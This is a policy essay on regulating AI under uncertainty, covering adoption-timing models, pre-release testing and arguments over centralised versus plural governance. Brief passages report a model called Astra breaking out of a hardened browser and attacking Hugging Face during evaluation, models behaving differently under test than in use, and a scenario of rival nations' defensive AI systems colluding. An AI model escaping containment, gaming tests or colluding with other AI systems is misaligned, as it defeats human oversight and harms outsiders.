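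In the two-period example, waiting is worth 3.2 only if the government lifts its ban once the technology proves safe. If the probability that it will do so is *q*, waiting is worth 3.2*q*, which is still better than adopting now if *q* is above 12.5 per cent. If the ban also costs 1 to set up and enforce, *q* must be above about 44 per cent. A ban that expires unless the legislature renews it would make *q* higher, but the ban might also expire while the danger remained.

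### When the prospect of learning favours going ahead

The economist Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that expecting to learn more doesn't always justify more caution. Suppose that if the technology proved harmful, what people learned in the first period would let them reduce the total loss from 30 to 10, even where they were already using it. Adopting now would then be worth 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 10, or 4.4, compared with 3.2 for waiting. The prospect of learning makes early adoption more attractive here because society can repair part of the damage afterwards.

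Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich (2000) modelled people consuming something whose damage builds up over time. If relative risk aversion, γ, is constant, the prospect of better information leads people to consume less today only when γ is below 1. Better information makes earlier restraint more useful, but it also reduces the need for restraint by letting people manage the damage better later. The second effect is stronger when γ is above 1.

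A dislike of risk does not always justify more precaution. In Jones's model, raising γ to 2 or 3 greatly reduces the extinction risk that society should accept. In Gollier and colleagues' model, the prospect of better information favours less restraint now at the same values of γ. The results are compatible because Jones's model concerns a single chance of extinction, while Gollier's concerns damage that people can adjust by degrees. A γ of 2 could therefore support strict limits on a system that might kill everyone and looser limits on one that gradually erodes people's skills.

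### Learning by waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses. If it does, the sectors using it suffer damage, and some of them cannot switch back. The damage is proportional to the technology's productivity, because a more capable technology does more harm when people misuse it. Society learns about the danger over time, regardless of how many sectors have adopted the technology.

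In their numerical example, the chance that a disaster will ever happen starts at 20 per cent, and a disaster that does happen takes 20 years on average to arrive. By Bayes's rule, that chance falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster and about 3 per cent after 40. The best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where the damage would be smallest and moving faster as confidence grows.

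If the old technology grows by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent, full adoption takes about 40 years. If the new one grows by 3.8 per cent, it takes almost 60. The paper's formula implies that the first sectors would adopt after about 9 years in the faster case and 18 in the slower one, so with faster growth, adoption starts earlier but finishes later. Switching becomes attractive sooner, but the possible damage also grows faster, and a few years' delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

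Without regulation, firms in this model adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be profitable for social media platforms but disastrous for democracy. A separate tax for each sector would correct this, but the government would need detailed knowledge of the damage in each one. A simpler rule would bar the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date and let firms in other sectors decide for themselves whether to adopt it.

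The 40 and 60 years illustrate the model and are not estimates for AI. Acemoglu and Lensman got the initial 20 per cent by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, and they assumed that the damage would be between one and five times a sector's output. They acknowledge that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse, or if early adoption helps people learn.

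### Learning by use

Gans models a case in which people learn about AI's harms only by using it. If the technology is harmful, the chance that people discover this in the first of the model's two periods equals that period's adoption as a fraction of full adoption. Under this assumption, people would learn nothing about harm from a laboratory trial with no real users.

Let *b* be the benefit of full adoption in one period, *d* the damage if AI is harmful, *μ* the probability that it is, and *δ* the weight of the second period relative to the first. If society can reverse adoption, adopting fully at once is worth

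*b* − *μd* + *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b*

The first two terms are the expected result of the first period. The third is the benefit of continuing if no harm appears. The total is positive when

*μ* < (1 + *δ*)*b*/(*d* + *δb*)

(The manuscript prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its payoff equation gives a plus.) With *b* = 1, *d* = 4 and *δ* = 0.9, society should adopt if the chance of harm is below about 39 per cent. Without learning, the limit would be *b*/*d*, or 25 per cent. When the chance of harm is between these two figures, society adopts despite an expected loss in the first period because of what it will learn.

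In Gans's model, optimists are people who would adopt AI even if they could learn nothing. If society cannot reverse adoption, the prospect of learning makes them more careful and makes some pessimists bolder. With the same numbers and a 20 per cent chance of harm, the best initial level of adoption is about 69 per cent, compared with 100 per cent without learning. With a 27 per cent chance of harm, it is about 45 per cent instead of zero. The table shows how the prospect of learning changes early adoption.

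| How society learns | Reversible adoption | Irreversible adoption |
|---|---|---|
| By use | Faster | Slower for optimists, faster for some pessimists |
| In the laboratory | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

The argument for faster adoption works only if harm grows with use and people notice it. In the earlier two-period example, the trial was worth 2.92 because it always revealed any harm. If a trial at a tenth of full scale had only a 10 per cent chance of revealing harm, as Gans's assumption implies, finding none would lower the probability of harm only from 20 to about 18 per cent. That would still be too high to justify expanding the trial, so the trial would be worth only 0.04. It would need at least a 53 per cent chance of revealing harm to be worth more than adopting at once. Incident reports, which Casper and colleagues recommend, could raise that chance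 without exposing more people.

Learning is also of little use if people have nothing safer to switch to. By the time a harm appears, the dominant kind of AI may be so far ahead that its rivals are no longer practical. Gans therefore suggests publicly funding several AI architectures, including ones that companies neglect.

### A limit that moves with the evidence

Neither model deals with companies that know more than the regulator and have reasons not to share it. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) study a firm that learns privately as it develops a technology and wants to go further than society would like. The development can't be undone, and the regulator doesn't know how fast the firm will learn, or whether it will learn anything. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore look for the policy with the best worst-case result across every way the firm might learn.

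That policy charges the firm a fixed fee to take part, lets it experiment freely up to a hard quota, and requires it to stop completely at the quota. Below the quota, the firm pays nothing extra to experiment more, so the policy doesn't distort its response to what it learns. If the firm becomes pessimistic enough to stop, society would want it to stop too.

The quota protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, when a firm is confident enough to continue but society, with the same information, would not be. Suppose the next stage of development earns 10 if it is safe and costs society 100 if it is harmful, of which the firm bears 20. The firm will continue if it thinks the chance of harm is below 33 per cent, but society would want it to continue only below about 9 per cent. A long period without accidents could lower the firm's estimate from 40 to 25 per cent, and the firm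 would then continue even though the risk was still far too high for society. Under a constant tax on each unit of development, repeated good news could keep a firm going in this way, with no limit on the possible losses.

A fixed quota would also hold back a technology that turned out to be safe, so a regulator should adjust the quota as it learns. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) extends the analysis to technologies that people learn about both by using them and by waiting. The policy with the best worst-case guarantee is then a speed limit, which caps the technology's scale at each date and changes as evidence arrives. It is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later, at least when the number of possible scales is finite. Firms may go more slowly than the limit if they want to keep the option of stopping.

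These results don't require a regulator to know what the firm knows, but the regulator still sets the limit using its own estimate of the danger. If that estimate is too low, the limit will be too high. The regulator must also be able to measure the technology's scale and stop the firm. A company could keep to a limit on computing power and still make its models far more capable by finding a better training method.

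### What delay costs people alive today

Delaying a technology denies its benefits to people who die before it arrives. The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If it succeeds, their yearly risk of death falls permanently to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as

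(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which means that *x* can be as high as 97 per cent.

This result depends mostly on the 1,400-year gain. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the average person should accept a risk of up to 33 per cent. The maximum acceptable risk would also vary more with age, from 67 per cent for someone with 10 years left to 25 per cent for someone with 60.

Bostrom also asks how long people should wait if safety research reduces the launch risk over time. The best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and research is slow. Suppose people face a constant 2.5 per cent risk of death each year, which gives them an average of 40 more years of life, and the launch risk starts at 20 per cent and halves every year. The best delay is then about two and a half years. If the launch risk fell only from 20 to 19 per cent in the first year, it would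 be better to launch immediately, because more people would die of other causes during that year than the delay would be expected to save.

Assuming a constant risk of death exaggerates the harm of a short delay. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is less than 1 per cent of the world's population. A constant rate of 2.5 per cent is about three times as high because it moves many deaths that would happen decades from now into the next few years. At the actual rate, the best delay is a little over four years in the example where the launch risk halves every year, and even the example with slower safety progress would justify some delay.

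Giving less weight to later years usually lengthens the best delay, since people then value centuries of extra life less. It can shorten the delay if life after superintelligence would be much better, because impatient people would want to enjoy that life sooner.

All these calculations leave out people who are not yet born. Bostrom notes that if future generations count, even very long delays can be best when they reduce the risk of extinction. An opening note in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* adds that choosing the best timeline overall would require considering other important factors. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, calls the accelerationist position abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and would probably benefit from life extension, but he worries that AI will kill him before he is 65.

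Under many combinations of assumptions, Bostrom favours reaching the necessary capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. A pause at that stage would let researchers test the actual system instead of a weaker predecessor, but its value depends on what the tests can find. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

### What testing before release can reveal

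Tests are better at showing that a system has a dangerous ability than that it lacks one. Astra needed to break out of a hardened browser only once to show that it could. A failed attempt would have proved much less, because a better prompt or more time might have led to success. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a summary of the international report, describes a similar problem with biological weapons. In 2025, tests could not rule out that new AI models would give novices meaningful help in developing such weapons, so major developers released the models with stronger safeguards.

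A system can pass many tests and still fail occasionally. If it passes *n* independent tests without failing, we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 1,000 clean tests, the rate could still be 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 failures a day in a system that people use a million times a day. With fewer tests, the possible failure rate is much higher. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before the 1986 disaster. At the same confidence level, nine successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28 per cent.

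This calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use, but models can alter their behaviour to suit the context, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). In the two-period example, suppose society tests the technology in the first period and adopts it if it passes. If the tests catch 90 per cent of harmful systems, waiting is worth 2.6. If they catch only half, waiting is worth 0.2, which is less than the 0.4 from adopting at once.

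Laboratory tests can also miss effects that depend on how people adapt. Gans gives the example of generative AI in schools, which may discourage students at first by making their work harder to assess, but in the long run may give them new and more personal ways to learn. A short trial could therefore make a useful tool look harmful, or make a social media algorithm look harmless if the damage appears only after millions of people have changed their habits. For effects like these, a gradual release with careful monitoring will usually reveal more than further laboratory work.

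That approach doesn't work for a system that could do its full damage at any scale, so developers have to rely on tests before release, despite their weaknesses. But the tests can be dangerous too, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. A laboratory test of such a system is itself a small trial, and the harm may be large if containment fails.

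## Why might uncertainty count against concentrated authority?

However society gathers its evidence about AI, somebody has to decide what that evidence allows. Under concentrated authority, one body, or very few, can decide for everyone which AI systems developers may build and release. Some people who take the dangers of AI seriously still oppose this, and uncertainty is one of their main reasons. Their argument has four premises:

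1. Nobody knows which AI policy is best.
2. A single authority's mistake affects everyone and leaves no other policy to compare it with.
3. When different bodies try different policies, people learn things that nobody knew beforehand.
4. Most failures are local, and society can survive them.

If these premises are true, AI governance should be polycentric, meaning that many partly independent centres make rules and can watch and correct one another. The argument draws on much older work about economic planning, political reform and shared resources.

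### Hayek, Popper and Ostrom

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek asked how an economy can use knowledge that no single person has. Much of this knowledge is local and short-lived, such as which machine is standing idle or which ship will sail half empty. A planning office cannot collect it all before it goes out of date. Prices help coordinate people's decisions instead. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and firms around the world use less of it without needing to know why.

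Hayek explained why planners lack knowledge but did not measure how much worse this makes their decisions. His reasoning applies well to everyday uses of AI, because a hospital or a school knows things about its own work that a national regulator doesn't. It applies less well to AI's most dangerous abilities. A handful of companies hold most of the knowledge about those, and a regulator with legal powers could demand it. Nobody knows some of what matters, such as how a much more capable system would behave. Market prices also don't reflect harm to people who take no part in the sale.

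In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper proposed asking how to prevent bad or incompetent rulers from doing too much damage, instead of asking who should rule. He favoured "piecemeal" reforms, small enough for people to see what each one does and change it if it fails. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that planners who remake a whole society at once cannot tell which measure caused which result. He added that they tend to suppress the criticism that would show them their mistakes.

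This argument is about method and doesn't rule out a single regulator. A national agency that publishes its reasons and answers to an elected parliament may be easier to correct than ten agencies that nobody watches. Popper's standard also counts against some private decisions, such as a company's release of a dangerous model's parameters, which nobody can undo.

In the 1970s, when many reformers wanted to merge small American police departments into large ones, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues compared similar neighbourhoods in and around Indianapolis. Neighbourhoods with small independent departments generally received better service than those under the large city force. Larger organisations, however, had advantages in specialised work, such as running crime laboratories.

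Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) examined fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that local people managed themselves. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for example, a rule from 1517 let villagers send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. Some of the other arrangements she studied failed. The ones that lasted tended to have clear boundaries, reliable monitoring, and penalties that increased with repeated offences.

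Ostrom's work shows that people can protect a shared resource without a central ruler. But the villagers of Törbel could see when a pasture was overgrazed, and they bore the loss themselves. An AI developer may harm people on another continent who have no say in its rules. Separate authorities can deal with this only if they have some way to settle disputes with each other.

### What people learn from different policies

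If a worldwide authority halted the development of more capable AI for ten years and no disaster followed, supporters would credit the halt and critics would say there had never been any danger. Neither side would have a country that had continued development to compare against.

A simple example shows how valuable such comparisons can be. A country has four regions and four possible policies, each with an independent, even chance of being good or bad. A good policy adds 10 a year if every region uses it, and a bad one subtracts 10. An authority that imposes one policy everywhere and cannot tell how well it is working averages 0 in each of two years. If it can recognise a failure and switch to another policy, its average in the second year is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0, or 5.

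If each region tries a different policy, the average in the first year is still 0. But there is a 15/16 chance that at least one policy is good, and every region can copy it in the second year. The average for that year is then 15/16 × 10 − 1/16 × 10, or 8.75.

The example assumes that the regions choose different policies, recognise the best one and copy it, which governments often fail to do. It also assumes that a policy that works in one region will work in the others, and that a failed trial does no lasting damage.

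A single authority could assign a different policy to each region, like the planner in Manski's work on diversification. The value of experiments is therefore a reason to vary policies, but it supports having several authorities only if we doubt that a single one would run the experiments well. A single authority would test only the ideas its own staff thought of or accepted, and it would judge its own results. It could also end any trial that might embarrass it.

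### Abuse and capture

A separate argument against concentrated authority does not depend on ignorance, because even a body that knew the best policy might use its power for something else. When the illustrative government added abuse of power to its list of possible catastrophes, both worst-case rules switched from restriction to a mixture.

One danger is capture, in which the industry gains influence over its regulator. Large AI companies have the money and expertise to influence a regulator, and they may welcome costly rules that keep out new competitors. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a country or company with a temporary lead could shape national and international regulation to make its lead permanent. A safety agency could then protect whichever country or company was ahead when governments created it.

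AI could also make abuse easier. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) explains that governments are limited by their dependence on soldiers, police and intelligence officers, who can refuse orders. A government that antagonises them or the communities they come from also risks losing power. Automated weapons and surveillance would weaken both limits, and a government might be able to predict protests and stop them before they had any effect.

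The danger exists inside companies too. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a hypothetical executive who shares unrestricted access to the company's next AI system with a few trusted researchers. Without proper oversight, members of the group could begin using it to gain power for themselves. A small group with a very capable AI system might not need the many conspirators that a traditional coup requires. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that someone could take over an automated army through a cyberattack or through instructions that insiders hid in its software.

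Nobody has yet carried out a coup in this way. But these scenarios rest on the familiar fact that repression needs the cooperation of many people, and they do not require an AI system to have goals of its own. If AI removed that need, a tyranny could last much longer than past ones have. The result might be as irreversible as some of the harms that supporters of precaution want to prevent.

The danger of abuse is a stronger reason to limit what any one body can do alone than to reduce regulation, since regulation might sometimes prevent abuse. An outside regulator with access to the company, for instance, might stop the hypothetical executive. To limit each body's power, a safety agency could be allowed to halt a training run but not to use the resulting model, and a court could be allowed to overrule the agency.

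### Restriction or resilience?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, compare AI to electricity and the Internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect its effects to be large but to take decades, with people remaining in control. They reject estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe because there are no similar past events or precise models to base them on. They want governments to prefer policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them prove wrong.

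Narayanan and Kapoor argue that non-proliferation policies fail this test. These policies limit how many people or organisations can obtain powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning open-weight models. They fail if someone steals a model, if a rival builds an equivalent one or if training becomes much cheaper. They also reduce competition, so more products depend on the same few models and share their flaws. Computer worms in the 2000s exploited a similar uniformity, because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

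They prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand, contain and recover from harm wherever it starts. In phishing, for example, criminals send deceptive emails to steal passwords. A model asked for a persuasive email cannot distinguish a marketer from a thief. But email filters and browser warnings can catch the fraud whether a person or an AI system wrote the message, and they still work if the thief switches to another model.

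Many of the measures Narayanan and Kapoor propose, such as early warning systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, would be useful however AI develops. They also favour riskier measures, such as open models and competition between regulators, which they concede could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise pursuing these cautiously and being ready to change course. A government can change course on competing regulators by merging them again, but nobody can recall an open-weight model.

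The American journalist Derek Thompson admires their essay but asks what happens if it is wrong. Thompson (2026) points out in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that cars changed the world without turning themselves into fighter jets, whereas an AI system that can write its own code might build a better system, which might then build an even better one. He concludes that even AI developers do not know all the risks that may emerge, and that governments may therefore need extraordinary powers to stop companies from selling dangerous products.

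Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026 in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call a government measure extraordinary to the extent that it restricts activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal democratic process. They accept that such measures are sometimes right but think they need a stronger justification. They also ask supporters to say where the restrictions would end, since each new model could become a reason for more. The question is fair, but a law could set limits, for example by tying restrictions to a capability threshold and expiring unless the legislature renewed it.

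The second essay also compares AI with nuclear weapons. Controls on nuclear weapons are at least partly enforceable because the weapons depend on materials that are hard to make, such as enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent barrier, because many people know how to build it and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. If restrictions can delay the spread of a dangerous ability by only a few months, the priority should be to use those months to prepare. On this view, OpenAI's limits on Astra's most advanced cyber abilities were worthwhile only if defenders fixed their systems before other models caught up.

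Kapoor and Narayanan find some support in the history of computer security. For years, anyone has been able to download programs that find software flaws far faster than people can. Defenders adopted these programs too, and gained more from them than attackers did because they had better access to their own systems. However, Kapoor and Narayanan admit that in the Internet's early days, fifteen-year-olds could for a time bring down major websites. Past success also doesn't show that defenders will keep up this time, because the older programs mostly just found flaws and people had to work out how to exploit them, whereas Astra could do both.

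Kapoor and Narayanan's most important concession is that the US federal government is bad at the work resilience requires. It would have to pass laws, fund them, coordinate its agencies and help hospitals, schools and power companies improve their defences, but procedures and opportunities to block action have accumulated for decades. Restricting a few companies is easier because the president can often do it alone. Kapoor and Narayanan would still rather repair ordinary policymaking, which society will also need for later technologies. But until hospitals' defences improve, their only protection may be the restrictions that Kapoor and Narayanan call brittle.

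### Defensive acceleration and plural AI

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain network, wants to speed up some technologies instead of slowing AI as a whole. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) calls for technologies that make defence easier relative to attack without giving central authorities more power. The "d" stands for several words, including decentralised, democratic and defensive, and "acc" stands for acceleration. Better software security would fit his description because it protects people without requiring them to obey a central authority.

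Buterin thinks that defence and democracy depend on each other. When attack is easy, he expects a war of all against all and then rule by the strongest, but he thinks free societies can survive without a powerful ruler when defence is easy. Defensive technology can therefore help make the fourth premise true, because it makes failures more likely to stay local. A city with good vaccines can survive an outbreak that might otherwise lead its government to seize emergency powers.

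The plan works only if people can identify defensive technologies in advance and develop them in time. A program that finds software flaws, for example, helps both attackers and defenders. According to a summary by Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, Buterin's essay also proposes holding AI users, deployers and developers legally responsible for harm, and creating a global "soft pause" mechanism in industrial-scale computing hardware. A soft pause might give defenders more time, but whoever could trigger it would hold great power over everyone else, so its design would have to address the same dangers of error and abuse as any other central authority.

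Ramez Naam, whose criticism of AI forecasts appeared earlier, makes a broader case for many competing AI systems. In a short post, he contrasts a "Singleton" world, which relies on one extremely powerful and well-designed AI, with a "Plural" world, in which almost everyone has access to powerful AI. He expects accidents and malicious use in the plural world but considers concentrated power the greater danger, because it caused some of the worst catastrophes of the past century, while the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments.

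A third possibility is a treaty that prevents anyone from building superintelligence. It would create no singleton, though it would need powerful enforcers. Naam also puts the burden of proof on those who want to concentrate AI, and demands extremely strong evidence. The strong precautionary principle puts the burden on those who want to build AI. In both cases, if nobody can get the evidence, the side that must produce it will probably lose, so the rule settles in advance a question that the evidence leaves open.

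In an interview in *Plural AI*, Naam (2026) gives more practical reasons. He argues that AI resembles the printing press more than nuclear weapons, and that rulers have long called technologies dangerous when they spread power to ordinary people. He cites a papal bull of 1501 that called for full control of the presses. He also wants developers to use one another's AI systems to check for faults, which would be impossible if there were only one system. These checks are useful only if the systems do not all share the same fault.

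Naam expects cyberattacks to get worse in the near future because attackers adapt faster than defenders can install new protections, but he thinks defenders will have the advantage in the long run. He would reconsider his preference for plural AI if he believed that a model "by itself could pose a material extinction risk". Wider access could not reduce that risk, since one uncontrolled model would be enough to cause extinction.

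### Uncertainty is not safety

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies to Narayanan and Kapoor's first essay. It accepts many of their proposals, including transparency rules and incident reports, but objects that they treat deep uncertainty about a danger as a reason to give that danger little weight. It compares their reasoning with a disagreement in early 2020, when some people saw COVID-19 cases growing exponentially and expected a pandemic, while others thought this prediction required too many unproven assumptions, which became certain only when it was too late to prepare.

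COVID-19 is a favourable example, since many alarming predictions turn out to be wrong. The AI Futures Project mentions one such case, the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910, and asks only that people use their best judgement about each danger. Narayanan and Kapoor do recommend preparing for catastrophes, so the criticism applies less to their views on resilience than to their reluctance to restrict AI before they have stronger evidence.

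The AI Futures Project's more serious objection concerns the limits of resilience, since defensive AI helps only if it is on the defenders' side. If every advanced AI system has goals that conflict with people's, attackers and defenders will both rely on systems they cannot trust. In one of the project's scenarios, American and Chinese AI systems that are supposed to protect their countries from each other make a deal between themselves instead. An email filter can stop a criminal's message, but a superhuman opponent could look for ways round every defence at once. The AI Futures Project therefore considers it more important to avoid creating such an opponent than to build defences, and warns that humanity may get "exactly one chance" to do so.

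It also questions whether the spread of AI helps governments respond to surprises. Officials can cut off a terrorist group's money more easily through a few large banks than through thousands of cryptocurrencies. Central control is useful when somebody has to act quickly and knows what to do, but dispersal works better when the central controller fails or makes the wrong choice. A country might reasonably want a few places where it can stop a known danger, as well as many defences against the dangers it misses.

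### Concentration in a few companies

Hayek's argument against a single public authority also applies to private ones. OpenAI did not know the best policy for Astra when it decided alone how to release the model. Anyone who uses the argument against a regulator should be just as troubled when the heads of three or four companies make such decisions for everyone.

Competition makes up for some of this. Companies can try different safeguards, and dissatisfied customers can leave. Naam argues that customers can switch between AI models easily because the models lack the network effects that kept people tied to particular operating systems. He thinks several rival companies with closed models are much better than one, and he would add open-weight models as a further check. But people harmed by someone else's AI cannot protect themselves by changing supplier, and voters cannot remove a company's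 board as they can a government. Governments, however, have powers of arrest and armed force that companies lack.

Critics disagree about whether regulation makes private concentration worse. Narayanan and Kapoor expect licensing to leave fewer firms in the market. The AI Futures Project replies that most non-proliferation efforts limit large companies or states, and so reduce both the concentration of power and the danger of misaligned AI. The effect depends on whom the rules cover. A licence that cost every developer $50 million would hurt a start-up far more than Google, but a rule for only the largest training runs would not affect the start-up. Strict public rules can therefore disperse private power if the companies do not capture the body that enforces them.

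### The premise that supporters of precaution deny

Supporters of precaution can accept that nobody knows the best policy, that a central authority's mistakes reach everyone, and that experiments are informative. But they deny the fourth premise, that dispersing authority keeps mistakes local, at least for the most advanced systems. That premise would fail if one developer's mistake could kill everyone. A country that went ahead while the others halted might provide a useful comparison, or it might cause a disaster that left no survivors. In the example with four regions, one trial could destroy all four before any region could copy the best policy.

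The premise that most failures would be local is also too weak to support the conclusion. Even if 999 out of 1,000 failures were local, the remaining one could do more damage than all the others together. Supporters of dispersal need to show that it would not make such a failure more likely, or that any added danger would be smaller than the danger of tyranny that dispersal removes.

The break-in at Hugging Face is evidence for both sides. Society survived it, people learned from it, and OpenAI built a new test based on it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect unsafe systems to fail in less important settings before anyone trusts them with serious decisions, and the break-in was such an early failure. But the attack happened during an evaluation, before any public release, and the victim was a company outside the experiment, which showed that a system can harm outsiders before anyone has decided to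 trust it.

Some defenders of dispersal allow for the possibility of a failure nobody could survive. Naam would reconsider his position, Buterin proposes a pause mechanism, and Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to be ready to change course. Supporters of precaution could limit a central authority to systems whose failure might be both global and irreversible, rather than put it in charge of every chatbot and diagnostic tool. Taleb and colleagues would limit the precautionary principle to harms of the same kind. The two sides would still have to agree on which systems those are, and on who could overrule the authority when it tried to add more.

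## When do many independent decision-makers make AI safer, and when more dangerous?

Whether separate authorities keep mistakes local depends partly on how their efforts combine. Adding laboratories to the search for a vaccine improves the odds of finding one, and a single success can protect everyone. But if the laboratories are storing a deadly virus, each additional one raises the chance of a leak that could start an epidemic.

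### Best attempts and worst attempts

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) applied this distinction to public goods, which benefit people whether or not they helped provide them. Economists had usually assumed that society gets the sum of everyone's contributions. Under Hirshleifer's "best-shot" rule, society gets only the largest contribution, and under his "weakest-link" rule it gets only the smallest.

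AI safety involves both rules. Finding a way to make AI systems reliably honest is a best-shot problem, as long as whoever finds it publishes it. Keeping a dangerous model off the Internet is a weakest-link problem, because the model gets out if any company holding it fails to contain it. The rule can also change partway through a project. Only one group has to discover a safety technique, but if every powerful system has to use it, everyone's safety depends on the developer who is slowest to adopt it.

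People tend to contribute too little to public goods because they can benefit from what others contribute. Hirshleifer showed that this free riding is worse under the best-shot rule, where most people can leave the work to somebody else, and milder under the weakest-link rule, where nobody can make up for a person who does too little. Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* reports experiments that strongly confirmed these predictions. Companies might therefore underfund safety research that rivals can copy, yet take containment seriously if they all believe that one escaped AI could ruin them.

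The companies may not all believe this, and containment may cost some of them more than others. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies Hirshleifer's rules to computer security and finds that adding participants makes a weakest-link system less reliable when their costs differ. Suppose effort *x* keeps a system secure with probability 1 − e<sup>−*x*</sup>, and each company values security at 1 and pays *c* for each unit of effort. A company acting alone stops when further effort would cost more than it gains, and the system's reliability is then 1 − *c*.

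If *c* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.4, a single company is 80 per cent reliable on average. Among four such companies, the lowest *c* averages 0.08 and the highest 0.32. Average reliability is then 92 per cent if safety depends on the most careful company and 68 per cent if it depends on the least careful, although the typical company is as careful as before.

Varian also found that the two kinds of problem need different laws. Where one party's effort is enough, courts can hold the party that can prevent a failure most cheaply liable for all the damage. In a weakest-link system everyone has to take care, and people who expect full compensation have less reason to, so a negligence rule works better. Under that rule, companies pay only if they fall below a set standard of care. With the best standard, the four companies would average 80 per cent again. But no court could collect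 damages after a catastrophe that killed everyone, so for the worst dangers the standard would have to be enforced in advance.

### Permissions and vetoes

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of combining fallible judgements. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it, while in a polyarchy one approval is enough. The table shows what happens when each reviewer independently approves 80 per cent of good projects and 30 per cent of bad ones.

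| Approval needed | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 80% | 30% |
| Both of two | 64% | 9% |
| Either of two | 96% | 51% |
| Any two of three | 90% | 22% |
| All three | 51% | 3% |

Each extra reviewer with a veto blocks more bad projects but also more good ones, while each extra reviewer who can approve a project alone lets more of both through. With two reviewers and equal numbers of good and bad projects, it is better to require both approvals unless a good project gains more than about 1.3 times what a bad one loses, in which case it is better to let either reviewer approve. A single reviewer is never the best choice in this example, except in a tie.

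A majority of three reviewers approves fewer bad projects and rejects fewer good ones than a single reviewer does. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) studies how much agreement a committee should require, given these two kinds of error and the cost of each evaluation. Even very large losses do not justify unlimited vetoes. If a bad project does 100 times as much harm as a good one does good, and the two are equally common, the best number of vetoes in this example is six. Adding a seventh would lose more value by blocking good projects than it saved by blocking bad ones, even if reviews were free. Six reviewers would already block almost three-quarters of the good projects.

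The AI industry is mostly a polyarchy, because each company can release its own models without its rivals' approval. Governments could add vetoes without reducing the number of companies, for example by requiring two separate agencies to approve the most dangerous releases. The outcome would then also depend less on who runs a single agency. *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) found that the quality of managers varies more over time in centralised systems. One reason is that a very capable person at the top makes many good appointments, and an incapable one presumably makes many bad ones.

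### The unilateralist's curse

Thomas Austin was one of many people who could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. In 1859, the landowner decided that a few would do little harm and imported at most about two dozen. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this case to illustrate what happens when any one of many people can take a risky step alone. The person who most overestimates the step's benefits is the most likely to take it, so such steps happen too often even if everyone means well.

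In their model, *N* people each estimate the value of an action whose true value is *V*. Their errors are independent and average zero, and each person acts if the estimate is positive. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors and *V* is negative, each person wrongly decides to act with probability

*p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*)

and the probability that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>

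If *V* is −1 and errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, one person acts wrongly 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one person does is about 50 per cent with four people and 58 per cent with five. The group goes wrong because its most optimistic member decides for everyone, even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased.

The same arithmetic applies to AI developers. If five of them each have an independent 5 per cent chance of making a catastrophic release, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or 23 per cent. With ten developers, the chance is 40 per cent. To keep the total at 5 per cent, five equally risky developers would each have to reduce their own risk to about 1 per cent.

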